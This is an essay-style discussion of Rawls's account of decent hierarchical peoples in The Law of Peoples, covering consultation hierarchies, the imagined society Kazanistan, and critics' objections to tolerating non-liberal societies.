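Members of a decent hierarchical society must have a say through the groups they belong to, even if they have no vote or free press. Rawls calls this a decent consultation hierarchy (§9.1), in which representative bodies take part in an established procedure and look after the interests that are important under the society's common good idea of justice.

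In §8.4 Rawls mentions that some universities choose their presidents by consulting every recognized group, while others let each member vote. The first method roughly resembles consultation in a decent society. A search committee might hear from professors, students and staff as groups, and then make its own choice.

### How the procedure works

Every person belongs to a group, and every group has a body that represents it. Members have a right to express political dissent at some point in the procedure, often when the group selects its representatives. The government must take a group's dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply that addresses the merits of the objection under the law as the courts interpret it (§7.3). Dissenters do not have to accept the reply and may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied. The government then owes them a fuller answer.

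Rawls gives the most detail when he describes Kazanistan, his imaginary Muslim society (§9.3). Its consultation hierarchy comes close to meeting six guidelines:

1. The rulers consult every group.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. Each group's body includes at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision but must weigh the views and claims of every body, and judges and other officials must explain and justify the decision if called upon.
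5. The decision follows the society's special priorities. One of Kazanistan's is to be a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the government states the fair terms on which it expects each group to cooperate.

Rawls expects non-Muslims to care less about some of Kazanistan's priorities than Muslims do, though he thinks both groups will regard them as significant. He calls the sixth guideline highly important, presumably because a government could otherwise cite a national priority whenever it wanted a minority to give something up.

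Rawls imagines assemblies where group representatives meet and members of the government answer their objections. Consultation "may influence the outcome", but he gives no group a veto.

### A complaint in Merova

Merova, the imaginary kingdom whose ministers honestly believe in its water law, buys grain for its reserve at a weekly market. One spring the ministry moves the market from Thursday to Saturday, when one religious minority is not allowed to trade. Farmers from that minority then have to sell to middlemen on Friday, for a tenth less.

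The minority families complain to the body that represents their congregations, and its members raise the matter in the assembly. The minister replies that the barges to the reserve now leave on Saturday night, and that grain left on the quay for two days gets wet. The representatives protest again. They accept what he says about the rain, but point out that the crown owns a roofed warehouse near the quay and that the same few hundred families lose money every week. The minister has to find out about the warehouse and cannot just repeat that the barges leave on Saturday. When he learns that it is half empty, he agrees to buy the minority's grain on Thursdays and store it there.

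The minister might instead have found the warehouse full and kept the Saturday market. He would still have followed the procedure if he had shown the representatives the figures and explained why he thought the loss was fair to their farmers. The farmers have a right to an answer on the merits, but the decision belongs to the minister.

### Why groups and not individuals

A liberal might ask why the farmers should need their congregations to speak for them. Rawls answers in §9.2 that a decent society might hold a view like that of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought people belonged first to estates, corporations and associations. On this view, citizens who vote as separate individuals come to care mostly about their private economic concerns, which weakens community bonds, while those who vote as members of a group supposedly consider the broader interests of political life.

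In a footnote, Rawls quotes Hegel's 1817 essay on a constitution that the king of Württemberg had proposed. Hegel objected to giving individuals the vote on the basis of age and property. He thought that a person's standing in the civil order came from an office, a position, or a skill that fellow citizens recognized, such as mastery of a craft. A twenty-five-year-old with an income of 200 guilders from land had no such standing, yet the constitution made him a voter. Hegel still sided with the king's liberal constitution against the conservative estates.

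Hegel argued in *Philosophy of Right* (1821) that civil society should appoint its deputies through its associations, communities and corporations. In 1843, Marx objected in *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* that this turns political rights into privileges of corporations, when they should belong to people as citizens. He also pointed out that in Hegel's scheme the owners of large inherited estates sit in the legislature in person, while the rest of civil society has to send deputies.

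Rawls could accept much of this description, since he says in §11.2 that a decent hierarchical society lacks the liberal idea of citizenship. But the problem Marx raises is real. If a shoemaker can speak only through his guild, its officers can silence him on matters unrelated to his trade, and if they expel him he may lose his only way into politics. Hegel's claim about broader interests is also empirical, and Rawls offers no evidence for it. Delegates whom a guild chose to protect its trade might well take a narrower view than individual voters.

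### Paternalism and shows of loyalty

Officials may tell dissenters that they are wrong, but they may not refuse to listen on the grounds that the dissenters are incompetent and unable to understand. Rawls says that would make the regime paternalistic. If Merova's minister said that the farmers could not follow an argument about grain storage, he would be denying that they can judge for themselves, an ability the kingdom relies on when it holds them to the law.

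Rawls draws here on Philip Soper, from whom he also took the requirement of good faith from officials. Fischer explains that Soper believed in a "right to discourse", which requires officials to answer moral challenges with moral justifications. On this view, the orders of a sovereign who does not permit such challenges are not law. Soper argues partly from mutual respect. Subjects respect an official's honest belief because they accept that people disagree about values, and they have no obligation to an official who does not accept this too.

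Rulers can also consult people without caring what they think. In note 12 of §9, Rawls says that discussions of Islamic political institutions often mention consultation, but that the caliph often consults to obtain a commitment of loyalty or find out how strong the opposition is. Rawls cites no source for this, and a ruler of any faith could do the same. Merova's minister, for example, could have summoned the congregations to endorse the Saturday market in public, or so that he could count how many people would defy it. Either meeting would satisfy the fourth guideline only if he also weighed their objections.

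### How far dissent may go

Rawls permits dissent only within "the basic framework of the common good idea of justice" (§9.1). This seems to restrict the reasons a dissenter may give more than the rules he may challenge. In Kazanistan, dissent led to reforms in the position of women once judges agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of justice. So a dissenter may challenge even an old and important rule by arguing that it neglects someone's fundamental interests. A member of Merova's minority could argue that nobody in high office understands what his people need in a drought. He would probably be outside that framework if he argued that the kingdom should have no official religion or that the people should elect its rulers.

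Rawls does not say what a government may do to a dissenter who exceeds the limits he sets on dissent. The government might be free only to ignore the dissenter, or also to stop him from speaking, and the difference matters a great deal if it wants an AI developer to censor political content. The word "permissible" suggests that the government may stop him, although the human rights to freedom of thought and against arbitrary arrest would limit how. The officials he criticizes may also be the ones who decide whether he has exceeded the limits.

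Shang describes how governments can use this kind of discretion to suppress selected critics in the name of national security, protest rules or even tax law without obviously violating any right on Rawls's list. A few prosecutions can frighten everyone else, so outsiders cannot infer from mild complaints that people are content. Shang would therefore count a society as decent only if it protected political expression, peaceful assembly, association and the right to form independent parties. These protections would make consultation much harder to fake, but they would also bring decent societies much closer to liberal democracy than Rawls intended, even if their rulers remained unelected.

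### Who belongs to which group

Rawls does not say in §§8 and 9 who draws up the list of groups. If the government does, it can influence which complaints it hears. If Merova had put all its religious minorities into one body, the larger ones could have outvoted the farmers' congregations, and the minister might never have heard about the Saturday market. Kazanistan has changed its hierarchy from time to time to make it more sensitive to people's needs, so the list need not be permanent. But a group without its own body would have to persuade another group's representatives to ask for a change.

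The second guideline puts every member of the people in some group, but some people would fit badly. A man who had left the minority's faith without joining the official one might end up in a trade guild with no interest in his religious liberty. Foreign workers could be worse off, because the guideline covers only members of the people and it is unclear whether they count. A decent society's law still imposes duties on them, as it does on everyone in its territory (§8.2).

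People can also disagree with their own group. A woman in Merova's minority might want daughters to inherit farms, while the elders who represent her congregation want only sons to. In *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics*, Wu quotes the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan's objection that tolerating decent peoples "lets down dissenting individual members". Wu replies that these dissenters have an institutional way to express their opinions and get adequate attention, and that nobody persecutes them for what they think. This is a good reply for the farmers, whose representatives took up their complaint, but a poor one for the woman, because the government has to answer only a group's dissent, and her elders may never pass hers on.

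In §9.2, Rawls suggests that where people such as women have long suffered oppression that violated their human rights, a majority of the members of the bodies that represent them could be chosen from among the victims. He presents this as one possible step, but insists that the consultation procedure must stop all such violations. Without such a majority, men could hold most of the seats on a body that represents women, because the third guideline requires only "some" members from the group itself. But Rawls does not say who would choose the majority, so a government could pick women who already agreed with it. The body could also only advise the rulers, even if its members were determined reformers.

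### Rulers whom nobody can remove

Fischer's sincere defender of apartheid, who listens to every objection and changes nothing, is also a problem for the duty to reply. Rawls's human rights requirement excludes him, but the same difficulty arises with smaller injustices. Merova's minister could each year refuse to use the warehouse and give a longer explanation than the year before.

The duty to reply would still constrain him somewhat. If he told the farmers that the crown could not afford a second market day, the traders could ask how it had afforded a new palace roof. A court could check his figures, as one did in the dispute over the herders' water. But this works only if people can compare his answers and he cannot dismiss the judges, and none of the six guidelines guarantees either.

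Shang argues that freedom to organize would put more pressure on rulers. One who kept ignoring widespread dissent would eventually have to accept reforms or rule by terror, and terror would violate even Rawls's short list of human rights. Without that freedom, a decent society depends heavily on the integrity of its rulers, which is one reason Shang expects such societies to be rare. Rawls offers Kazanistan as a sign that the government of a decent society can work as long as its rulers neither favor the rich nor come to enjoy power for its own sake. That condition excludes the cases in which people most need protection from their rulers.

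Shang concedes that some liberal governments also respond badly to their citizens, so the standard for decent societies cannot be too demanding. But voters can replace a liberal government that ignores them, whereas Merova's farmers would have to wait for the crown to appoint a better minister.

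## Kazanistan and its critics

Kazanistan is the only decent society Rawls describes in any detail, and he gives it about three pages (§9.3). He asks readers to imagine an "idealized Islamic people" whose law does not separate religion from the state. Islam is favored, and only Muslims may hold the highest political and judicial offices or influence the government's main decisions, including foreign policy. Followers of other religions may practice them without fear and keep most of their civic rights. The government encourages these communities to maintain their traditions and take part in public life.

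The minorities have lived in Kazanistan for generations, some because of conquests long ago and some because the people allowed their ancestors to immigrate. Rawls says that Muslims do not treat them as inferior and that they face no "arbitrary discrimination", so he evidently does not regard the bar on high office as arbitrary. Non-Muslims may join the army and rise to senior command, although only Muslims have the authority to declare war. The rulers hope that opening the army to the minorities will strengthen their loyalty. They believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country of their birth and will be if it treats them fairly. So far the minorities have supported the government in times of danger.

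Kazanistan's rulers have not sought an empire, partly because its theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty rather than a military one. Dissent has led to reforms in the rights and role of women, though Rawls does not say what women can do now that they could not do before. He considers Kazanistan decent but not perfectly just.

### Where Rawls found his material

Rawls says that a society like Kazanistan has some precedent. In note 17 of §9, he compares its rulers' religious doctrine to one found in Islam some centuries ago, and mentions that the Ottoman Empire tolerated Jews and Christians and even invited them to Constantinople. He takes the doctrine's content from an essay by Roy Mottahedeh, a historian of Islam at Harvard. The doctrine has four principles: God wills the religious differences between peoples, only God may punish wrong belief, communities with different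 beliefs should respect one another, and everyone is born with a belief in natural religion. In note 18, Rawls cites the historian Bernard Lewis and says that the spiritual interpretation of jihad was once common in Islamic countries.

These precedents support individual features of Kazanistan but not their combination. The Ottomans tolerated other religions while they conquered much of southeastern Europe and the Middle East, so their example gives no reason to expect a government with Kazanistan's religious tolerance to share its peaceful foreign policy.

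In *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy* (2020), the political theorist Murad Idris traces the example through Rawls's drafts, letters and notes. Idris shows that Rawls worked on the book's material from 1992 but invented Kazanistan only in March 1998, during the final revisions. That month Rawls wrote to a colleague that he worried his last work "may strike people as loony". He also kept a copy of Mottahedeh's study of consultation in the Middle East from the ninth to the eleventh centuries, which may be the source of his remark that caliphs often consulted people only to secure their loyalty.

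In *The Kazanistan Papers*, an Arabic essay that borrows its title from Idris, Mohamed Rahmouni (2025) of the University of Tunis El Manar reports that the German philosopher Wilfried Hinsch sent Rawls a file on Islam and democracy in 1994. Hinsch pointed out that shura, the Islamic idea of consultation, was very close to Rawls's consultation hierarchy, which Rawls had already taken from Hegel. Rawls also asked Mottahedeh to suggest a Muslim people, past or present, with Kazanistan's features, so he seems to have designed the society first and looked for a real example afterwards.

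In *Kazanistan* (2013), the philosopher Antoine Hatzenberger considers whether Rawls's "idealized Islamic people" is still a utopia. Rawls never explained the name, but Rahmouni reports that Hatzenberger guesses it comes from Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan in Russia. According to Rahmouni, Hatzenberger also asks why the Ottomans should be the only precedent when Rawls could have looked to Muslim Spain.

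### What the example is meant to show

In note 16 of §9, Rawls calls his remarks about decent societies "conceptual". He asks whether people can imagine such a society and whether they would judge that liberals should tolerate it if it existed. He does not claim that one exists. He adds that no reasonably just democracy exists either if the standards are very high.

Jenkins (2005) defends this approach in *Being Liberal Abroad*. Many of Rawls's critics start by giving everyone in the world the rights of a liberal citizen, which rules out non-liberal societies in advance. Rawls wanted his readers to look at a non-liberal society before judging it. Kazanistan is useful for this because it has none of the torture, conquest or corruption that would make readers reject it immediately. A reader who still refuses to treat it as an equal must be objecting to the established religion and the reserved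 offices themselves rather than to the abuses that often accompany them.

But Rawls says that a society like Kazanistan might exist, not only that people can imagine one. He also offers the whole theory as a "realistic utopia", which he defines in the Introduction as an "achievable social world". A coherent description of a society does not show that the society could last.

Tesón and others object that rulers whom nobody can remove rarely respect rights for long. Rawls concedes in note 16 that this may be true. The concession does not affect the conceptual question, but it considerably weakens the claim that Kazanistan is achievable, because that claim depends on rulers who do not become corrupt.

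The political theorist Stephen Macedo offers a better defense in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another* (2004). He argues that a people deserves full respect only if it really governs itself. Dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged must have a voice, and those in power must respond to it. Governments that practice "overt or veiled forms of tyranny" do not qualify. Macedo discussed these ideas in 2003 at a conference on human rights in Qom, Iran.

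If Macedo is right, evidence about real autocrats does not refute Rawls, because he never asked anyone to tolerate them. It only shows that his argument applies to fewer societies, possibly none.

### The best we can hope for

Rawls ends §9.3 by saying that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for". The alternative, he thinks, is a cynicism that sees the good of life only in terms of power. *Rawls and the Rediscovery of Liberal Hope* (2025) points out that Rawls writes repeatedly of "our hope for the future" in *The Law of Peoples*.

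The legal philosopher John Tasioulas replies that nobody has to accept this pessimism. His *From Utopia to Kazanistan* (2002) connects the example to what he calls Rawls's human rights minimalism. This matters because if Rawls's list of human rights is too short, a society can honor every right on it and still leave its members' reasonable hopes unmet. A non-Muslim lawyer in Kazanistan, for example, might reasonably hope to become a senior judge.

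The remark is also strange coming from Rawls, who thought liberal democracy was superior and achievable. He may have meant only that Kazanistan is the best to hope for from peoples who will not become liberal. But he had read an argument that Muslim societies could do better. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited", he cites the Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im on how a reinterpreted Islam could support constitutional democracy. Idris quotes a letter from February 1997, a year before Rawls invented Kazanistan, in which Rawls called An-Na'im's book "fascinating" and said it argued for reforming Sharia to allow democracy and the equality of men and women.

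Rawls could answer that An-Na'im was describing what Islam should become, not what most Muslims already accepted. But Kazanistan's theologians and judges are imaginary, and they are not obviously more realistic than An-Na'im's reformers, so Tasioulas seems to be right on this point.

### Islam as the example of a non-liberal society

Rawls could have invented a Confucian kingdom or a Catholic monarchy instead of a Muslim state. In a second article, *The Kazanistan Papers*, Idris (2020) connects this choice to the "Muslim Question", the tendency of European and American thinkers to treat Islam as a special problem for liberal politics. Idris also finds a wide gap between the Islam of Rawls's philosophy and the events recorded in Rawls's own files. Rahmouni lists some of the files' contents, including press reports on the rape of Muslim women in Bosnia and articles about the war in Afghanistan.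 None of this visibly affected Rawls's Kazanistan, which Rahmouni describes as a state without history, neighbors or foreign relations.

That is slightly unfair, since Rawls does mention old conquests, immigration and times of danger. But he names no neighbor and says nothing about colonial rule or foreign invasion, which have shaped the institutions of many Muslim countries. A people with that history might have its own reasons to care whether liberal societies recognize it as an equal.

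Rawls praises Kazanistan's rulers for being "unlike most Muslim rulers", implying that most have sought empire and territory. In this respect he disparages Muslim rulers, whom some critics say he idealizes. He is no kinder to European monarchs, saying in the Introduction that England, France, Spain and others fought for territory, true religion and glory. But he attributes the later peace between democracies to their institutions, which give them no cause to attack one another, and Kazanistan's peacefulness partly to its theologians' views on jihad.

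Loubna El Amine, a political theorist at Northwestern University, makes the more serious objection that decent societies are impossible on Rawls's own account. As El Amine reads him in *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West* (2021), Rawls wanted political philosophy to start from the institutions of modern states and to avoid disputed claims about human nature. He mostly follows this approach in explaining the rise of Western liberal democracy, which he traces to the religious diversity that followed the Reformation. But he constructs Kazanistan from Islamic values, not from the institutions of any existing Muslim people. He also gives it, without saying so, a diverse population, a modern state and a place in the international system, the features he uses to explain why Western societies became liberal. El Amine argues that a society with those features should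 become liberal too.

"Impossible" seems too strong. Many European states had diverse populations for centuries before they became liberal democracies, so a society could have the same features and remain decent for a long time. Still, El Amine's argument makes it doubtful that Kazanistan would stay as Rawls describes it.

She also complains that inventing a society cuts off the conversation, which should begin with an attempt to understand the non-Western world as it is now. Mottahedeh, Rawls's main authority on Islam, could have helped with this. Idris notes that in 1995 Mottahedeh published a reply to Samuel Huntington's theory of a clash of civilizations. Mottahedeh stressed how much Muslims differ from one another, and objected to the assumption that religion determines what Muslims do when nobody assumes the same about Christians. A developer that used Kazanistan as a profile of its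 Muslim users would make the mistake Mottahedeh warned against.

In Rawls's favor, El Amine and Idris found evidence in his papers that he worried about these problems. El Amine says Rawls was deeply concerned about ethnocentrism and struggled to describe non-Western societies. According to Rahmouni, Rawls rejected the labels "traditional" and "civilized" because he did not think they were neutral. His choice of a Muslim people can also be read as an offer of equal standing to a society without requiring its state to become neutral between religions. Someone who believes that no human authority may set aside God's law could not easily accept such a state.

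### Whether Kazanistan has already reformed

Rahmouni doubts that the offer of toleration is genuine. He thinks the features that make Kazanistan acceptable (consultation, better treatment of women and a peaceful interpretation of jihad) all answer liberal worries about Islam, so that Muslims earn toleration by first becoming nearly liberal. Mottahedeh tried to find toleration in Islamic history, whereas Rawls, in Rahmouni's view, was practicing liberal values on an imaginary people.

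Jenkins offers a partial reply. In her account, dissenters in Kazanistan argue from the principles and texts of their own doctrine, so a reform that liberals welcome is not necessarily a liberal import. She compares them to the Muslim Women's League, which argues for women's equality on Islamic grounds and says that Islam must be "the driving force" of change. The League shows that Muslim women sincerely make such arguments. But it is an American organization whose right to publish is protected by the United States Constitution, so its existence is weak evidence of what would happen to a similar group under rulers who could close it down. Jenkins also admits that details about life in Kazanistan are "rather sparse", and that people who reject its basic idea of justice can only emigrate.

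Rahmouni's objection also shows that the example is a limited test of toleration, because Rawls has the judges agree with the women. A harder case would be a Kazanistan whose judges listened carefully, replied in good faith and left the old norms in place. That society would not be decent if the norms violated women's human rights, but it apparently would be if they were merely unequal, and liberal readers might then find it much harder to accept as an equal.

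### Proposals of real candidates

Förster looked for decent societies among existing states, partly to check that the category was not just something liberals had constructed that could justify imposing their principles on others. In 2012 she identified Oman, Qatar and Singapore as decent. She also examined Brunei, Samoa, Tonga and Bhutan. Singapore has no state religion, so she at least does not treat Islam as the standard case. But she admitted that three countries were weak evidence for her larger claim that decent societies keep the peace with one another and with democracies.

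Oman resembles Kazanistan most in its foreign policy. According to the BTI Project (2026), which assesses governments around the world, Oman has carried messages between the United States and Iran, and between Saudi Arabia and Yemen's Houthis. Its domestic politics resemble Kazanistan's less. The BTI Project describes Oman as an absolute monarchy in which the sultan rules by decree and appoints the entire cabinet, and the 2026 report records an election in which no woman won a seat.

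Oman includes its different communities. According to a Middle East Institute article that draws on the work of the Oman scholar Marc Valeri, the late Sultan Qaboos kept a balance between them in politics and business. But the state's new institutions also reduced the independent power of Sunni, Ibadi and Shia leaders and brought them under his authority. A visitor could see that every group was represented without knowing whether any representative had ever told the sultan he was wrong.

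Oman could still be decent in Rawls's sense, since a sultan who appoints his own ministers could also listen to objections and answer them honestly. Rawls can stipulate that Kazanistan's rulers do this, but anyone who makes the same claim about Oman has to find out what people complained about, what the government replied, and what happened to those who complained again.

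## Rawls's reasons for tolerating decent peoples

Even if Oman's government answered complaints honestly and changed course when they had merit, Omanis still could not vote their ruler out. Rawls has to explain why a liberal government, which thinks people everywhere should have that right, should treat such a country as an equal and not press it to change.

### The view Rawls opposes

Many liberals disagree about which version of liberalism is best but agree that non-liberal societies fail to treat people as truly free and equal (§7.2). They would therefore argue that these societies are always proper targets for some political, economic or even military sanction, and that liberal foreign policy should gradually push every society toward liberalism.

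Rawls says that the inference begs the question. Whether liberals may sanction a society depends on which principles should govern relations between peoples, and those principles have to be worked out first. In §11.1 he gives the same reply to philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who would place all the world's individuals in one global original position. The parties there would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, so every non-liberal society would fall short. Rawls objects that this assumes from the start that only liberal societies are acceptable.

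Rawls is right that a step is missing. Parents can treat one of their children unfairly without giving the neighbors a right to fine them. But a cosmopolitan could supply the step, for example by arguing that governments matter only for what they do for individuals, so an injustice to individuals always gives outsiders some reason to act. Rawls's method is open to the same complaint. He supports his reply with an original position in which the parties represent equal peoples, and someone who doubts that internally unequal societies deserve equal standing will say that this begs the question in Rawls's favor. Maffettone (2015), in *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, notes that Rawls's critics assume that all societies should be liberal. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the assumption is false, so Rawls still needs reasons of his own.

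### The argument in steps

Most of his reasons appear close together in §7.3. In order, they are:

1. Liberal peoples need strong reasons to deny respect to another people.
2. Decent peoples honor human rights, consult their members, answer dissent, and would accept the same principles for relations between peoples as liberal peoples do. Liberals therefore lack the most obvious reasons for denying them respect.
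3. Denying them respect may wound their self-respect and cause great bitterness and resentment.
4. It is good for people to feel attached to their own culture and take part in its public life, which is a reason to let a people decide its own future.
5. Decent societies can reform themselves, and may be more likely to become liberal if liberal peoples respect them.
6. Liberals who are confident in their own institutions can wait for this.
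7. These considerations outweigh the lack of liberal justice in decent societies, so liberal peoples should recognize them as equals.

Rawls's argument rests only partly on caution. In §11.2 he accepts that governments imposing sanctions may be mistaken or arrogant, but he says that decent institutions also have features that deserve respect. So a liberal government would still have a reason to hold back even if it knew exactly how to reform Kazanistan and was certain to succeed.

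### Why decent peoples would choose the same principles

In the original position, someone representing Merova, the imaginary kingdom with the honest ministers, would not know whether it was large or small, or strong or weak. A principle that let states fight for glory or the true religion would not appeal to her, since Merova does not want such wars and might be the weaker side. She would want other peoples to respect Merova's independence and keep their treaties with it. She could accept the principle on human rights because Merova's own idea of justice already requires them.

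Rawls argues in §8.4 that collective bodies can be equals in dealing with one another even if they don't treat their own members as equals. A government can consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, for example, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. This answers the objection that Merova demands equality abroad while denying it at home. Rawls adds in §17.1 that decent peoples cannot dismiss equality between peoples as a Western idea, because they could not reasonably expect any other relation.

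Decent peoples' agreement to Rawls's eight principles is not very surprising, since he defines such peoples as peaceful and respectful of human rights. It shows that a society could follow all eight principles without becoming liberal, but it gives little indication of which existing governments would accept them.

Beitz and Pogge raise a problem at an earlier stage, when liberal peoples choose principles among themselves. They think liberal peoples would choose a longer list of human rights and a principle for sharing wealth between countries, which would exclude decent peoples. Maffettone replies that the parties know they represent liberal societies, which already guarantee liberal rights at home, so repeating these rights in international principles would be redundant and would reduce each people's control over its own affairs.

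Katzer disagrees, arguing that a liberal people might fear that an anti-liberal party would one day win an election, and might want foreign pressure as insurance. Maffettone objects that this confuses a theory about peoples who comply with one about peoples who do not. But, as Katzer points out, parties who fully intend to comply can still guard against a danger they foresee, just as people who sign a contract in good faith often include a penalty for breaking it.

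### Respect and resentment

In §17.2 Rawls considers whether the world would be better if all societies had to be liberal. He thinks liberals who say yes overlook how peoples would then regard one another. If liberal peoples felt contempt and decent peoples felt resentment, relations between them would suffer, whatever happened inside each society.

Resentment alone cannot justify toleration, because outlaw states also resent sanctions. Resentment matters more when a people has good grounds for it, so this part of Rawls's argument depends on the claim that decent institutions deserve respect.

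Concern for self-respect can also count against a decent society. Rawls says in §16.1 that liberal and decent societies must both guard against social ranks that require shows of deference, because these can unjustly wound those who must defer. A non-Muslim lawyer in Kazanistan might be similarly hurt to learn that she can never become a senior judge. Rawls stipulates that Muslims do not treat her as inferior, but he does not explain why Kazanistan's pride as a people should count for more than her own.

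*Beyond Democracy Promotion* (Williams, 2021) summarizes a partial answer from David Reidy. On Reidy's reading, pressing a decent society to change disrespects both the people as a collective agent and its individual members, who can think for themselves and already have ways to argue for reform. This is a good reason for outsiders not to take over the lawyer's campaign, but a weaker reason for them to refuse if she asks for their support.

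### Self-determination

Rawls says little about why self-determination is valuable, but Katzer suggests two ways to defend it. One starts from Rawls's view that peoples are agents, since any agent needs some room to pursue its own aims. The other starts from the good of individuals, who share a commitment to their political institutions and want to keep them. The second should appeal more to liberals, but it weakens as more members of a society reject its institutions.

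Macedo bases respect for peoples on self-government and denies that cultural diversity could justify that respect. If it could, he says, justice would depend on "brute facts" about what people happen to believe. Members of a political community tax one another, make common rules about property and family life, and may draft their young people to fight. They are also responsible for the results. Americans take responsibility for what happens in Mississippi in a way they do not for what happens in Ontario. Macedo suggests that a self-governing people's mistakes are "theirs to make".

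The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks why a group should gain this standing by forming a state, when religions and other groups within a state do not have it. Macedo answers that only political communities take on all these tasks. That explains why people care so much about belonging to one. But the power to tax, draft and imprison is also a reason for outsiders to worry about members who have little influence over how their government uses it.

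Governments can also claim to speak for their people without asking them. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, argued that Asian societies value family and community more than Western ones do, and free expression less. Macedo quotes Jack Donnelly's reply that if this is true, Asians "can be trusted" to exercise their rights in ways that fit their values. An AI developer should be cautious when a ministry tells it what the country's people want to hear.

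Benevolent absolutisms, which honor human rights but do not consult their people, are a useful test of Rawls's argument for tolerating decent peoples. Huseby (2018) points out in *In or Out?* that their position is unclear, because Rawls excludes them from the Society of Peoples but does not want other peoples to use assistance or sanctions to make them well-ordered. Maffettone (2016) argues in *Should We Tolerate Benevolent Absolutisms?* that the best version of Rawls's argument gives no conclusive reason to exclude them.

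Consultation seems to matter more than culture to the case for toleration. A benevolent monarch's subjects can also be attached to their culture and resent foreign contempt, so if these feelings were the main reasons for toleration, Maffettone would seem to be right. Macedo's argument distinguishes decent peoples from such subjects more clearly, because people who have no say in decisions do not govern themselves.

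### Incentives and criticism

Rawls thinks liberal governments and the United Nations should not even pay decent peoples to become more liberal (§11.3). A decent people may request a loan to pay for reforms, but the lender should not give this loan priority over others. Private citizens may raise money to encourage reform abroad.

Rawls is more permissive about criticism. Macedo reads him as asking liberal peoples to refrain even from official criticism of decent ones, but Rawls writes in §11.2 that raising critical objections is "the right of liberal peoples" and does not violate a decent society's integrity. If a liberal government may criticize Kazanistan openly, toleration can hardly require a chatbot to conceal the same criticism from someone there who asks for it.

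Katzer thinks a longer list of human rights would threaten self-determination less than Rawls suggests, because governments rarely use force over human rights except in the gravest cases. He concludes that Rawls's way of weighing self-determination against liberal justice is reasonable, but that preferring a longer list is also reasonable.

### An alternative to democracy promotion

Williams uses Rawls to argue that Western governments should stop promoting democracy abroad. Supporters of democracy promotion usually say that democracy is right in principle, makes the world safer and helps countries develop. Williams draws on a 2014 critique by Lazarus, who argued that commercial and strategic interests often override the principle, that interventions and fragile new democracies have undermined security, and that some authoritarian states have developed successfully. Lazarus wanted governments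 to promote a more participatory form of democracy, but Williams would replace democracy with decency as the minimum that liberal foreign policy expects of other societies.

Tolerating decent peoples would change how liberal governments give aid. Under Rawls's duty of assistance, a liberal government could help a burdened society build a system of consultation that fits its traditions, without insisting on elections. The government would stop helping once the society's institutions could protect basic rights.

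The change would be smaller for societies that are well-ordered but not liberal, if only because there may be few of them. Förster identified just three decent states. Rawls's argument for equal respect does not cover an ordinary dictatorship that imprisons its critics.

### The prediction of reform

Rawls predicts only that a decent society "may be more likely, over time" to become liberal if liberal peoples respect it. In §15.5 he points out that religious toleration began as a truce between hostile faiths and only later became a moral principle. This shows that people can come to believe in an arrangement they first accepted out of necessity, but not that respect from outsiders helps them do so. Reidy observes that today's liberal powers went through their own struggles, revolutions and reforms, which supports the claim that societies can change from within but not the claim about respect.

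Macedo gives some reasons to expect pressure to fail. Many people in formerly colonized countries resent Westernization, and women there often prefer gradual compromise to renouncing their traditions. Williams reports Lazarus's conclusion that nobody can confidently say Western democracy promotion has caused lasting democratization in the countries it targeted. Lazarus also found a backlash among governments and populations. Katzer notes that scholars disagree about the effects of a milder form of pressure, tying development aid to human rights.

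Lazarus's conclusion is a reason to doubt that pressure works, but respect might not work either. The policies he criticized also included attempts to build new states after wars, in places that Rawls would not have called decent. A closer test of Rawls's prediction would compare non-liberal societies that outsiders had pressed to reform with similar ones that they had treated as equals.

### If reform never comes

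Kazanistan's judges might listen carefully to non-Muslims for fifty years and still exclude them from high office. Williams thinks liberals should be prepared to tolerate such a society permanently, and much of Rawls's argument would support him. Kazanistan would still honor human rights and answer dissent, and most of its members might value their institutions.

Rawls's prediction of liberal reforms is part of his argument for toleration. At the end of §7.3, he includes the encouragement of such reforms among the benefits of mutual respect that outweigh the injustice in decent societies. If no reforms follow, there are fewer benefits to outweigh that injustice.

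The case against sanctions would remain strong, because sanctions are meant to force a decision on a people that governs itself. The case against incentives would be weaker, because Kazanistan could decline a liberal government's offer to pay for training non-Muslim judges. Rawls's main objections to such offers, that they would cause conflict and might look coercive, are also predictions and may be wrong in a particular case. After fifty years without progress, a liberal government could reasonably make the offer.

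## The charge that this toleration is inconsistent with liberalism

Some critics of Rawls think liberal governments should not treat a decent hierarchical society like his imagined Kazanistan as an equal. They accuse him of accepting in other societies what he would reject in a liberal one, and of describing decent societies in a way that conflicts with his own account of democracy. If they are right, a consistent liberal could not adopt his position even if all his predictions about respect and reform came true.

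### Tolerating doctrines and tolerating governments

Rawls presents the toleration of decent peoples as an extension of the respect a liberal society shows for its citizens' religions and philosophies, as long as citizens pursue these in ways compatible with a reasonable political idea of justice (§7.1).

Tan objected to this comparison in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998), when Rawls had published only the essay, and developed the objection against the book in *International Toleration* (2005). He argues that liberals at home tolerate many views about religion and the good life, but only from people who accept liberal institutions, whereas Rawls asks them to tolerate the rejection of those institutions abroad.

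A liberal state leaves alone a Catholic who believes that only men can be priests and that everyone should convert. If he joins a party that wants to reserve the presidency and the highest court for Catholics, liberals will let the party meet, but they will not regard the constitution it proposes as one acceptable option among several. Rawls agrees, since he calls a comprehensive doctrine unreasonable if it cannot support a democratic society. But Kazanistan, his imagined example of a decent hierarchical people, reserves its highest offices for Muslims, so it is much more like the Catholic party after an election victory than like the Catholic Church.

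Tan also thinks that Rawls argues in a circle. According to Tan, Rawls cannot say that demanding liberal rights everywhere would be intolerant, because people first need a theory of justice to tell which societies deserve toleration. Tan cites Charles Beitz, who suspected that Rawls started from a "pre-theoretical" belief that liberals must tolerate decent peoples and then fitted his theory to it.

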